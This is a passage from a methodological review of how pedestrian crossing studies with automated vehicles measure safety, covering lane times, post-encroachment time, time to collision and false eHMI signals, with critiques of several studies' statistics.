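The remaining time is probably the walk across the far pavement to the target. Pedestrians spent less than a third of the total time in the lanes, so a change in total time is weak evidence of a change in exposure to traffic.

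The total time was 20.28 s with an eHMI and 18.50 s without one. The eHMI had no significant effect on the time in either lane but lengthened the wait on the pavement, so most of the extra 1.78 s probably came before participants entered the road. They may have been waiting for the light to confirm that the AV would stop, which would have delayed them without exposing them to traffic. In their discussion, Colley and colleagues list shorter crossing times among the benefits of the eHMI, which contradicts this result.

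The paper gives the same two averages, 20.28 s and 18.50 s, for both mixed and fully automated traffic. This looks like a copying error, but it may be a coincidence, because the published standard deviations imply a difference of about 1.8 s in both comparisons.

Time in the first lane rose from 2.69 s on day one to 3.19 s on day three, while time in the second lane didn't change significantly. The overall average implies that the first lane took about 3.2 s on day two, so the increase seems to have come between days one and two. Over the three days, the total time fell from 20.24 to 18.65 s and the average feeling of safety rose from 1.77 to 2.38 on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants may have walked more slowly because they trusted the cars to stop. They may also have stepped out earlier and paused in the lane until a car stopped, which would be more dangerous.

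The averages fit both explanations. If the lane was 3.5 m wide, the extra half second could mean that everyone slowed from 1.30 to 1.10 m/s, or that one crossing in six included a 3 s stop. The standard deviation is weak evidence for occasional stops over a general slowing. It rose from 1.10 to 1.54 s, but would have risen only to 1.30 s if everyone had slowed by the same proportion, so some crossings probably lengthened much more than others.

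Pedestrians can also take longer to cross the first lane than the second without hesitating. Someone who starts at the edge of the lane and accelerates steadily to 1.4 m/s over one second takes half a second longer to cross that lane than the next one. The two lanes differed by about that much in this experiment, although participants who were already walking when they reached the road would have lost less time.

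A single unusual crossing can distort an average lane time. In the browser version, 84 crossings with an eHMI had an average first-lane time of 5.89 s and a standard deviation of 21.94 s. One crossing of about 200 s could produce both figures if the other 83 averaged 3.5 s. Colley and colleagues attribute the American participants' longer crossings to three people who took a longer route. Such cases are easy to spot when a study also reports the median and plots the paths.

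### Why a shorter time isn't always better

The same lane time can result from very different behavior, but other data from the trial can help tell the possibilities apart.

| Time in the lane | Possible reason | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Hesitation | Stops or backward steps while a car is approaching |
| Long | Distraction | Slow walking with the eyes on a phone |
| Long | Confidence | Slow, steady walking in front of a stopped car |
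| Short | Efficient walking | A steady speed from one side to the other |
| Short | Escape | A sudden increase in speed as a car gets close |
| Short | Retreat | Leaving the lane on the side where the person entered |

*Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that changed lane crossing durations in opposite directions. The 54 participants wore a headset and used a handheld controller to cross two lanes in simulated rain. Two driverless trucks stopped in the near lane and hid a car in the far lane that didn't stop. Each warning used the words "Caution blind spot" or an alarm sound.

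When the words were on the side of the truck, participants waited 1.20 s longer before entering the near lane and then crossed it 0.39 s faster, but their safety didn't improve significantly on either of the study's two measures. When the hidden car projected the words onto the road ahead of it, participants took 0.22 s longer to cross the far lane, and both safety measures improved. The alarm had no significant effect on crossing times or safety. Ranking the three warnings by shortest lane time would therefore wrongly put the words on the truck first.

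Ye and colleagues also show why stops need to be treated separately. Across the four conditions, participants stood still for 8.66 s before the near lane and took 2.80 s to cross it, then stood still for 2.70 s before the far lane and took 2.52 s to cross it. The road had no refuge in the middle, so participants must have waited those 2.70 s on the road, in or at the edge of the near lane. Including this wait would raise the time in the near lane from 2.80 s to about 5.5 s.

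That wait can also protect the pedestrian by giving them time to check the far lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* therefore also applies its test for misled pedestrians to the wait, in trials where a yielding car in the first lane has an eHMI.

Fast walking is also an ambiguous sign of safety. A literature table in *Wait or cross?* (2026) includes a headset study with 48 participants, in which people who walked faster were less likely to be hit. It also includes a video study of 546 pedestrians in Dhaka, where running was associated with wide roads, uncontrolled intersections and crossing in front of faster vehicles. Moving faster gets people out of danger sooner, but they may be running because they chose a dangerous moment to cross.

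### Phones and longer crossings

Distraction is a common explanation for long crossings. In *Analysis of Distracted Pedestrians Crossing Behavior*, Sulle, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2025) had 29 people aged 15 to 25 cross a simulated intersection with traffic signals. They crossed without a phone, while using a virtual phone, and while using the phone with an LED warning light that came on when they stepped onto the crosswalk. Sulle and colleagues conclude that phone use significantly lengthened crossings.

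Their tests don't support this. Comparing all three conditions gave p = 0.41, and comparing crossing with and without a phone gave p = 0.71. The study may have been too small to detect a real effect, so it doesn't show that phones are harmless either.

The abstract emphasises that walking speed and the time spent looking at the phone predicted how long people took to cross. The result for speed is true almost by definition, since time is distance divided by speed. The link with looking at the phone could also be automatic, because someone who takes longer to cross has more time to look at it. Measuring looking time as a share of crossing time would reduce this problem. A fair test of distraction would compare the same people's crossings with and without a phone, then check whether any extra time came from slower walking, stops or a longer route.

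### Time in the path of a moving vehicle

Researchers who want to measure exposure to traffic should report the time in the path of a moving vehicle separately from the time in each lane. They can calculate it from the position log by adding up every moment when all of these conditions hold:

- The participant's body overlaps the strip of road that the vehicle will drive over.
- The vehicle is moving and has not yet passed the participant.
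- At its current speed, the vehicle would reach the participant within a set time, such as 5 s.

Without a time limit, a car several hundred metres away would count as a threat. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the data and check whether a different limit changes the result. A braking car counts as a threat until it has stopped or slowed enough to fall outside the limit.

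This measure distinguishes walking confidently in front of a stopped car from hesitating in front of a moving one, even if both take 4 s, but it doesn't show how close the car came to hitting the person. Walking across a car's path for 1.4 s gives the same result whether the car is 2 s or 4 s away, and running across halves the exposure even if the car misses the person by a few centimetres.

### Rooms, treadmills and controllers

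The equipment can change lane crossing duration more than an eHMI does. In a small room, participants have to start just before the virtual lane and stop just after it, or even do both inside it. Someone who starts and stops inside a 3.5 m lane, taking one second to reach 1.4 m/s and one second to stop, needs 3.5 s to cross, compared with 2.5 s at a steady speed, and the extra second is unrelated to traffic. If people also slow down for fear of hitting a wall, the last lane will be affected most.

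Zou and colleagues give limited space as one of the main reasons most headset studies use only one or two lanes. Their own four lanes spanned 13.4 m, excluding the pavements. A treadmill takes up less space, but a motorised belt can force people to walk at a set pace or respond late when they speed up or stop. A treadmill that moves in only one direction also makes it difficult to sidestep or cross diagonally.

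When people move with a controller or keyboard, the software usually sets their maximum walking speed. They can spend longer in a lane by pausing, pushing the stick less far or taking a longer route, but they can't run unless the programmer has allowed it. Lane times in such a study can show hesitation, but not how fast someone would naturally walk.

Colley and colleagues compared German participants who walked in a headset with others who used a keyboard and mouse. The average time in the first lane was almost identical, at 3.03 s and 3.01 s, but the second lane took 2.52 s in the headset and 1.90 s with the keyboard. They classed both lane times as comparable using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one explanation than another. The data fit "no difference" about seven times better than "a difference" for the first lane, but fit "a difference" about three times better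 for the second, which is evidence against treating the second-lane times as comparable.

To check their headset, Sulle and colleagues had six people each cross eight times both in the headset and at the real intersection. Crossings took an average of 0.31 s longer in the headset, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 s shorter to 2.2 s longer, and one person was 2.9 s faster in the headset while another was 2.7 s slower. The check is therefore too imprecise to rule out that the headset changes crossing time by more than the half-second change Colley and colleagues found in the first lane.

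## Measuring safety margins and near misses

A car that misses a pedestrian by 0.1 s and one that misses by 4 s both add nothing to the collision count. Measures of closeness distinguish the two and give a value for most crossings, so studies that use them need far fewer participants. Detecting a 0.3 s change in the average safety margin would take about two dozen people, assuming the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 s across participants. Detecting a halving of collisions at the rate in the French experiment would take 900.

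Waiting and crossing times can't replace these measures. Ye and colleagues point out that they describe how people decide and move, but not whether people had enough time to spare.

### Four measures of closeness

- Safety margin = time when the car reaches the crossing path − time when the pedestrian clears it.
- Post-encroachment time (PET) = time when the second road user enters the conflict area − time when the first one leaves it. The conflict area is the patch of road that both pass over, and either of them can go first.
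- Time to collision (TTC) = time until contact if both keep their current speed and direction. For a car heading toward someone standing in its path, this is distance ÷ speed. If the two are not on course to collide, there is no TTC. Researchers usually report the lowest value during the encounter.
- Minimum distance = the smallest gap between the car's body and the pedestrian's.

The safety margin equals post-encroachment time (PET) if the pedestrian crosses first and "path" means the strip of road that the car drives over. If the margin instead starts when the pedestrian reaches the far edge of the lane, it is shorter than PET.

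### The same crossing with two cars

Suppose a pedestrian starts 1.8 s after a 4.0 s gap opens and walks at 1.4 m/s across a 3.5 m lane. A car 1.95 m wide approaches down the middle of the lane at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). In one version, the car keeps its speed. In the other, it starts braking 32.5 m away and stops 2.5 m short of the crossing path, as in the Leeds experiment by Lee and colleagues.

A pedestrian treated as a point leaves the car's strip at 3.75 s and the lane at 4.3 s. The car that keeps its speed arrives at 4.0 s. The braking car is still 10.5 m away at 3.75 s and 7.1 m away at 4.3 s.

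| | Car keeps its speed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin, to the far edge of the lane | −0.30 s | No value (1.35 s if the car stopped braking) |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.25 s | No value (1.51 s if the car stopped braking) |
| Lowest time to collision | No value | No value |
| Minimum distance while the pedestrian is in the lane | 0.35 m | 7.1 m |

The first car is another example of the earlier case, where the margin is negative but there is no collision, and PET is positive. Although the car misses the pedestrian by about a third of a metre, TTC is undefined because the pedestrian is always on course to get clear in time.

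The braking car never reaches the path, so the first two measures cannot be calculated. The figures in brackets are the car's distance divided by its speed when the pedestrian gets clear. If the car later sets off again and the software records PET then, the result mostly reflects how long the car waited.

TTC is useful when someone has to change speed or direction to avoid a collision. Suppose another pedestrian starts after 2.4 s in front of the car that keeps its speed, notices it at 3.0 s and runs the rest of the way at 2.5 m/s. This person also has a PET of 0.25 s, and the minimum distance is larger, at 0.6 m. But just before they started running, their TTC was 1.0 s.

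The measures also suit different behaviors. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), a trial with a real AV on a fixed track, used PET for people who crossed in front of the vehicle. The plan was to use TTC for those who stopped to let it pass, but too few did so to analyse. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure works everywhere. The simplest version of TTC assumes that both road users move along one line, which suits cars following each other. For crossings, the software has to predict the outlines of both road users in two dimensions.

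### Unchanged timings, smaller margins

In 2019, Lee and colleagues offered an early framework for using these measures to judge eHMIs. Each of their 14 participants faced 144 pairs of cars travelling at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In the 1,008 trials where the second car braked, 18% of crossings happened while it was braking.

In those roughly 180 crossings, neither initiation time nor crossing time differed reliably with car speed. But the safety margin, the distance left between car and pedestrian, fell from 7.14 m at 25 mph to 5.48 m at 30 mph and 4.36 m at 35 mph.

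The car's movement alone can produce such a decline. Suppose a pedestrian always finishes crossing 0.5 s after the car would have arrived without braking. With the braking and stopping points used at Leeds, this is what remains at that moment:

| Initial speed | Distance to the crossing path | Car's speed by then | Time left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6.5 m | 4.1 m/s | 1.6 s |
| 30 mph | 6.1 m | 4.6 m/s | 1.3 s |
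| 35 mph | 5.7 m | 5.1 m/s | 1.1 s |

The pedestrian's initiation and crossing times are the same in all three cases, but the safety margin is half a second shorter at the highest speed. A researcher who looked only at those times would conclude that speed made no difference.

The size of the effect at Leeds is uncertain. Lee and colleagues define the safety margin as lasting until the second car reaches the crossing path, but don't explain how they calculated it when the car stopped before the path. They print the same test result for initiation time and crossing time, which is probably a copying error. The stated deceleration at 25 mph, 2.72 m/s², would stop the car in 23 m, not the stated 30 m. The published degrees of freedom suggest that only about ten people contributed to the comparison, probably because the others didn't cross during braking at every speed. With so few people, the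 test could have missed a small difference in the timings.

Over the three blocks of trials, participants crossed more often during braking and less often after the car had stopped. Practice can therefore reduce the average safety margin, because less time is left when participants cross during braking. If every participant sees the eHMIs in the same order, this effect could be mistaken for a difference between designs.

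People can behave more cautiously and still have a smaller safety margin. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (Che, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 33 people crossed a virtual port road between driverless vehicles. When stacked containers blocked their view, participants waited longer but had a shorter PET. Part of the drop may be due to the programming, which also gave the vehicles a narrower detection zone when containers were present.

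Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared trucks with cars in the near lane of a two-lane road. They measured the safety margin in the far lane as time advantage, the car's predicted arrival time minus the pedestrian's. With trucks in the near lane, participants reached the far lane 1.0 s later and their time advantage over the far-lane car was 1.5 s smaller. In their statistical model, the later arrival accounts for 27% of this reduction. Ye and colleagues attribute the rest to the blocked view, but that share would also include the effect of any other difference between trucks and cars.

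### Where to draw the line

Researchers often convert margins into a percentage of unsafe crossings, but they use different cut-offs. The French researchers used a safety margin of 1.5 s. *Driving With Hemianopia X*, a driving-simulator study of people who had lost half their field of vision, classed encounters as unsafe if PET fell below 1 s and counted contact separately. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) used a cut-off of 5 s for pedestrians in Dhaka and cites other studies that used 4 or 6 s.

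The higher limits are for selecting encounters to analyse, and an encounter below the limit isn't necessarily dangerous. With a 5 s limit, every crossing in a 4 s gap would count as a conflict. The classification also depends on the endpoint used. In the example above, a pedestrian who starts after 0.4 s has a PET of 1.65 s but a margin of 1.1 s to the far edge of the lane. With a limit of 1.5 s, the crossing is safe by PET but unsafe by the margin to the far edge.

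*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that there is no agreed threshold for a dangerous time to collision (TTC), except at very low values, because many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. A study that reports a percentage of unsafe crossings should therefore set its threshold in advance, show whether other thresholds change the result, and plot the full range of safety margins.

A limit in seconds also doesn't account for the car's stopping distance. At 1.5 s from the crossing path, a car is 17 m away at 25 mph and 23 m away at 35 mph. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 8 m and 15 m to stop, respectively, excluding reaction time. Dividing the available distance by the stopping distance gives 2.1 at 25 mph and 1.5 at 35 mph, so the faster car has a smaller safety margin. A value below 1 means the car can't stop in time.

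Such measures need checking with simple cases. For the near lane, Ye and colleagues compared the deceleration a vehicle needed with its actual deceleration, using this formula:

initial speed ÷ (actual deceleration × delay)

The delay is the time when the pedestrian leaves the conflict area minus the time when the vehicle would arrive without braking. As the delay grows, the vehicle has to brake harder, but the formula gives a lower value. The formula is also wrong when the pedestrian leaves first and the delay is negative. Ye and colleagues treat lower values as safer, yet their lowest value, −13.73, corresponds to a pedestrian who left the conflict area only 0.1 to 0.2 s before the vehicle would have arrived. If they used the formula as printed, their near-lane safety results are unreliable, including the improvement they reported for the projected warning.

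### People without a margin

An average safety margin, like an average CIT, covers only the pedestrians who crossed, and leaving out collisions removes its worst values. Even when there are no collisions, a useful warning can make the average look worse.

Suppose six of ten people cross without a warning light, with margins of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 s. With the light, the three with the largest margins wait instead, and the other three cross as before. The average margin falls from 1.27 to 0.73 s, although nobody who crosses has less time than before. The number of people with a margin under 1 s stays at two out of ten. The average alone would make the light look harmful, so it helps to also report close crossings as a share of all trials.

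### Evasive action

Two crossings can have the same PET even if one person walked calmly and the other ran to safety. Time to accident can distinguish them. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the TTC when someone first takes evasive action. For the runner in the earlier example, it is 1.0 s. To measure it, the software must log sudden changes in speed or direction by both the pedestrian and the car, and the researcher must decide beforehand how large a change counts as evasive action.

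A car's braking can also be worse than PET suggests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the driving software Autoware.Universe in 150 encounters with vulnerable road users at a crosswalk. There were no collisions, and PET was at least 5 s in 99 runs, which by itself would make the software look very cautious. Yet in 41 runs (27%), the AV braked less hard than it needed to when it began slowing in order to stop 0.75 m short.

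The same time margin can be safe with one car and dangerous with another. *AETHER* (2026) simulated pedestrians and riders entering an AV's lane when the AV was between 0.5 and 6 s away. Three of the four driving systems hit someone only at the two shortest times. The fourth, VAD, hit half of those who entered 2 s ahead of it and some who entered as much as 4 s ahead. The tests used only a few street scenes, but they show why margins are hard to compare between studies where cars brake and studies where they don't.

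### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near-miss measures can stand in for crashes only if near misses are more common where crashes are more likely. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road. It says researchers check such measures mainly by looking for a statistical association with crashes. An association can help a city decide which roads to examine first, but hard braking is weak evidence about pedestrians' safety margins in a simulator.

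A stronger test is to predict the number of crashes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare events, offers a way to do this without crash records. One version works as follows:

1. Divide the observation time into periods, such as the cycles of a traffic light.
2. Find the shortest PET in each period and put a minus sign in front of it, so that a higher value is more dangerous and zero means contact.
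3. Fit a curve to these values.
4. Extend the curve past zero to estimate the probability of a crash in one period.
5. Multiply by the number of periods in a year.

The curve gives the probability that the worst value in a period is at most *z*:

G(*z*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the curve's position, σ its spread and ξ how quickly the dangerous end tails off. The probability of a crash is 1 − G(0). *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a related version that fits a curve to the TTCs of the conflicts it identifies, instead of the worst TTC in each period.

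The prediction depends heavily on a part of the curve where there are few or no observations. Suppose that μ is −1.5 s and σ is 0.4 s, so the closest encounter in a period typically has a PET of about 1.5 s. Small changes in ξ then have a very large effect:

| ξ | Probability of a crash per period | Crashes expected in 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 91 |
| −0.2 | 0.1% | 10 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

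A short study usually can't estimate ξ precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The method also assumes that the worst encounters are independent, but they aren't if people cross in groups or the same participant crosses repeatedly.

Anowar and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict pedestrian crashes at nine junctions in Dhaka from two hours of video of each. Police had recorded 36 daytime crashes between vehicles and pedestrians there over five years. Their seven models predicted from 0 to 698 crashes, and the model that best fitted the near misses predicted 41.

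That close match depends on a correction. With the usual formula, the same model predicted 388,392 crashes, or about 24 a day at each junction. Anowar and colleagues attribute the excess to pedestrians' habitual risk-taking. To correct for it, they subtracted the average risk plus 1.45 standard deviations from the risk in each traffic-light cycle and counted only the positive remainders. They chose the 1.45 themselves and compared the predictions only with crashes at the same nine junctions.

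The published figures suggest a simpler explanation for the excess, which is that the researchers did not put a minus sign in front of each PET. With the minus sign, μ should be negative, but in the most basic model it is +2.3 s, close to the average PET of 2.2 to 2.5 s at the junctions. Without the minus sign, the formula gives the probability that PET is above zero, which is true of almost any encounter without contact. With that model's parameters, more than 80% of traffic-light cycles would contain a crash. The correction then removes most of these false crashes. The correction also explains why the basic model predicted no crashes, since that model gives every cycle the same risk and so no cycle exceeds the average. The study is therefore poor evidence either for or against predicting pedestrian crashes from near misses.

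Near-miss scores face other objections even when they are calculated correctly. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that they rest mainly on assumptions about how road users will move, rather than on direct calibration against collisions. *Simulating the Unseen* concludes that such measures can rank encounters by severity but can't reliably estimate the absolute risk of a crash. On that view, a longer average margin with an eHMI can be evidence of safer crossing, but a 20% longer margin does not mean 20% fewer crashes.

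Near misses and crashes may also have different causes. Many near misses end safely because someone noticed the danger and reacted, which may not happen before a crash. An eHMI that gives attentive participants another half a second might therefore not help a pedestrian who never looks at the car.

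## Judging which condition is safer

A shorter crossing initiation time (CIT) can mean that pedestrians understood the car better or that they checked too little. To tell which, researchers have to look at what pedestrians did in front of cars that kept going and how much time they had left.

### Patterns across several measures

These are the main patterns to look for when comparing a new design with a baseline.

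| Result with the new design | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Earlier starts when the car yields, with margins and crossings in front of non-yielding cars unchanged | People recognise yielding sooner. Crossing is quicker, with no sign that it is less safe. |
| Earlier starts when the car yields, but more crossings in front of non-yielding cars | People are readier to cross whatever the car does. The design is probably less safe. |
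| Earlier starts when the car yields, but smaller margins | People rely on the car to finish stopping. The risk depends on how reliably it does. |
| Later starts and fewer crossings in front of non-yielding cars | People are more cautious. Crossing is slower but probably safer. |
| Later starts and smaller margins | The design may confuse or distract people. |
| Better ratings, but the same behavior | People feel more comfortable. Their safety may not have changed. |

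A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a measure is unchanged. Suppose that in each condition, people cross in 20% of 200 trials where the vehicle doesn't yield. Even if all the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 8 percentage points lower to 8 points higher, so the new design could still raise the crossing rate to 28%. To claim that a design is no less safe, researchers should use a non-inferiority test, which means stating beforehand the largest increase they would tolerate, then checking that the whole interval lies below it.

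### Why yielding and non-yielding trials need separate results

In a non-yielding trial, someone who accepts the gap and starts sooner has more time to spare. In a yielding trial, an earlier start may mean crossing while the car is still moving. An average CIT over both kinds of trial also depends on how many people crossed in each, as in this invented example with 100 trials of each kind per condition:

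| | Without eHMI | With eHMI |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding trials | 100 crossings, mean CIT 5.0 s | 100 crossings, mean CIT 4.5 s |
| Non-yielding trials | 60 crossings, mean CIT 0.4 s | 20 crossings, mean CIT 0.4 s |
| All trials | 160 crossings, mean CIT 3.3 s | 120 crossings, mean CIT 3.8 s |

With the eHMI, pedestrians start crossing sooner when the car yields and cross less often when it doesn't. The overall average crossing initiation time still rises by half a second, because it no longer includes 40 of the quickest starts.

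Safety margins need separating too. In the 2019 Leeds experiment, when the car travelling at 30 mph begins to brake, it would reach the pedestrian's path in 2.4 s at its current speed. That time falls to 1.3 s about 3.2 s later, then rises without limit as the car comes to a halt. A pedestrian who used to wait for the car to stop and now crosses while it brakes will therefore have a smaller margin, even if they judged the car correctly.

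Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates people's ability to tell two situations apart from their general readiness to act. Applied to crossing, it compares the share of people who cross before a yielding car has stopped with the share who cross in front of a non-yielding one:

d′ = z(share crossing when the car yields) − z(share crossing when it doesn't)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people distinguish the two kinds of car better.

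| | Cross early when the car yields | Cross when it doesn't yield | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eHMI | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Design A | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Design B | 70% | 38% | 0.83 |
| Design C | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |

Designs A and B increase early crossings equally, but only A helps people distinguish yielding cars from non-yielding ones. B makes people more willing to cross whether or not the car is yielding. Design C has the highest d′, but 50% more people cross in front of non-yielding cars with it than with no eHMI. The higher d′ can't make up for that increase, because crossing in front of a non-yielding car can be fatal, while waiting unnecessarily only takes a few seconds.

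### Feeling safer without crossing sooner

The pedestrian results in Colley and colleagues' *eHMI for All* fit the last row of the table of patterns. Forty people aged 21 to 30 each completed 18 short scenarios in a headset, six as a pedestrian, six as a driver and six as a cyclist. The AV had a light band in half of the scenarios. Across the three roles, participants reported higher perceived safety with the band (1.62, against 0.64 without it), higher trust and lower mental demand. As pedestrians, however, they did not enter the street or finish the scenario significantly sooner with the band.

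The band's effect on entry time differed by role, with drivers entering the junction 1.26 s sooner and cyclists 1.40 s later. The gain in perceived safety showed no sign of depending on role, so perceived safety rose whether entry times were earlier, later or unchanged.

The script made the pedestrians' waiting times less informative. Colley and colleagues told them that one of the vehicles would stop, and the next AV to arrive after 18 s did. The pedestrian scenarios lasted 28.3 s on average, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 s, as would be expected if nearly everyone waited for that AV.

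The time before entering the street is harder to interpret. Its standard deviations were 7 to 9 s, while total times varied much less, so people who entered early must have taken longer over the rest. Participants took about 13 s on average from entering the street to finishing, although the room was only about 7 m long, which takes some 5 s to walk. Many had probably stepped into the area that the software counted as street and were waiting there for the AV. If they entered before the light came on, their entry time can't reflect the light's effect.

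Every AV that lit its band also stopped, so the experiment can't show whether the band would lead people to step in front of a moving car. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that messages about not yielding still need testing. Participants read beforehand that the band would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross, although the researchers describe its meaning as unexplained. The higher ratings therefore apply to a signal that people already understood.

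### Signals in two lanes

On a road with several lanes, a correct signal can still mislead pedestrians. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of AVs travelling at 14.4 km/h, 4 s apart. In every trial, the AVs in one lane yielded and those in the other kept going. Some AVs had a sign telling the pedestrian what to do ("Walk" or "Stop"), some had a sign describing what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no sign.

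The table gives the average wait and the average post-encroachment time (PET) for the near lane.

| Signs | Wait before crossing | PET in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.63 s |
| Near lane only, "Braking" or "Driving" | 8.9 s | 1.68 s |
| Near lane only, "Walk" or "Stop" | 7.6 s | 1.82 s |
| Both lanes, "Braking" or "Driving" | 15.0 s | 1.61 s |
| Both lanes, "Walk" or "Stop" | 13.6 s | 1.91 s |
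| Near lane "Braking" or "Driving", far lane "Walk" or "Stop" | 14.2 s | 1.21 s |

Signs in the near lane shortened the wait and signs in both lanes lengthened it, but PET fell in every case. Judging by waiting time alone would have favored the near-lane signs if shorter waits were considered an improvement, or signs in both lanes if longer waits were taken to show caution. The combination with the smallest PET had signs in both lanes.

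Each average pools trials in which the near-lane AV yielded with trials in which it didn't. A drop in PET could mean that people crossed while the near car was braking instead of after it had stopped, or that they crossed closer to a car that kept going, which is more clearly dangerous. The paper also includes a statistical model of serious conflicts (PET below 1.5 s) that accounts for whether the AV yielded. The paper describes some pairs of signs as reducing the risk because their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with no signs, though, the coefficients imply higher odds of a near-lane conflict for every combination, including odds 3.8 times as high with "Braking" or "Driving" in both lanes. The model also adjusts for waiting and looking times, which the signs change, so these odds don't measure the signs' full effect.

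The clearest evidence of confusion came when the AV in the far lane yielded but the AV in the near lane, which displayed no sign, kept going. The researchers classed 24 of the 45 participants (53%) as misled when the far AV's sign read "Walk", compared with 5 (11%) when it read "Braking". "Walk" applied only to the far lane, but a pedestrian at the kerb could easily take it as permission to cross the whole road. Participants nevertheless rated the "Walk" and "Stop" signs as more useful and satisfying than the others.

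That classification is based on short waiting and looking times. Some people wait and look only briefly even without a sign, so the 53% needs to be compared with the share of ordinary trials that meet the same criteria. The paper also uses this classification to help explain conflicts. This is partly circular, because someone who steps out after a short wait is more likely to be close to a car. Counting the people who stepped in front of the non-yielding near car would be a more direct test.

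### When the light is wrong

If a light comes on only when the car is going to stop, people can cross safely without watching the car, so researchers need a false signal to find out whether they still watch it. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people this way in a CAVE.

A car came round a blind bend at 30 mph and either stopped or drove on. In three quarters of the trials where it yielded, a bright band pulsed around the car. The pulsing began a second before the car started braking for half the participants and a second after for the others. The researchers told everyone that a lit car was yielding and that an unlit one might or might not be. Participants saw 18 correct signals in the first 36 trials. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car did not slow down and arrived less than 3 s later.

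Up to then, the results favoured the light. When it was on, people entered the road sooner, trusted the car more and felt less at risk. Only four of the 53 participants in the main analysis had been on the road as the car passed in any of the 12 earlier non-yielding trials. In the failure trial, 19 of the 53 (36%) were on the road as the car passed. Some were more than a metre into the road, and the car hit them. Others stepped out, noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back.

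The 53 participants don't include seven people whom Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded for often walking in front of non-yielding cars. These seven were on the road or already across it in 83 of their 126 non-yielding trials, including the failures. Their behavior looked unrealistic, and the results were generally the same with all 60 people included. But excluding people based on the outcome under study removes the riskiest participants, so readers need both sets of results, which the researchers provided.

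The experiment's design also made misuse more likely, because the researchers brightened the light after some pilot participants overlooked a fainter one. In the later Leeds study of crossing at night, a false light did not significantly change how many people crossed. The 36% therefore applies to a conspicuous signal that people had just learned to trust and is not a general rate.

People relied on the light less after it failed once. When it failed again twelve ordinary trials later, only five of the 53 were on the road, all from the group whose light came on late. A false-signal trial can therefore measure each person's untrained reliance only once. Averaging several such trials would make the eHMI look safer than it was at the first failure.

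Trust ratings don't follow behavior closely enough to replace this test. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* distinguishes overtrust, an attitude, from overreliance, the behavior that can result from it. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2025), crossing behavior recovered quickly after a car failed to yield, while trust took longer to recover. That study also compared an eHMI that signaled the car's state with one that signaled its intention. Pedestrians repeatedly mistook slowing for yielding when the state eHMI lit up, yet they rated the two eHMIs equally well.

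### The case for eHMIs

eHMIs can do more than make people cross earlier. In the headset study at Minho, people started crossing sooner in front of yielding AVs that showed a steady light. They also crossed less often in front of non-yielding AVs if the flashing light came on early enough. Both effects are desirable. In the three-day experiment, participants waited longer on the pavement when the vehicle had an eHMI.

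People also continue to use the car's movement. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee et al., 2024) tested 30 people in a headset and measured the percentage of crossings, the number of collisions and CIT. Participants could recognise a yielding car from its movement and crossed more often when it was yielding to them.

*Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* describes a controlled outdoor field test in which 21 people, over three sessions, held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. With experience, they felt safer crossing close to a yielding AV if it had an eHMI. This confidence is a benefit if the AV reliably stops, but would be dangerous if it didn't.

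An eHMI that occasionally fails may still be worth having, depending on how often it fails. Suppose pedestrians meet 10,000 AVs that signal that they are yielding and 1,000 that don't yield. A warning light on the non-yielding AVs cuts crossings in front of them from 35% to 25%, which is 100 fewer crossings. If 1% of those crossings would have ended in a collision, the warning prevents one collision. If the yielding signal is false once in 1,000 times, pedestrians see ten false signals, and at the 36% rate from the CAVE experiment about four of them step out. If a car hits one of those four, that collision offsets the one the warning prevented. If the signal is false only once in 100,000 times and the same share of pedestrians who step out are hit, the benefit would be about a hundred times larger than the harm.

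Hardware faults are only part of that failure rate. In the two-lane experiment, the displays worked correctly, but pedestrians could still apply a message to the wrong car. On a busy road, this mistake might be much more common than a broken light.

### Combining measures into one score

A single score makes it easy to rank designs, but the ranking depends on how much weight each measure gets. No experiment can settle how many dangerous crossings a second saved is worth. Suppose design A gets people moving 0.6 s sooner but raises the share of crossings in front of non-yielding cars by 4 percentage points, while design B saves 0.2 s and lowers that share by 2 points. If a second saved counts as much as 10 percentage points, A scores 6 − 4 = 2 and B scores 2 + 2 = 4, so B ranks first. If it counts as much as 20, A scores 12 − 4 = 8 and B scores 4 + 2 = 6, so A ranks first.

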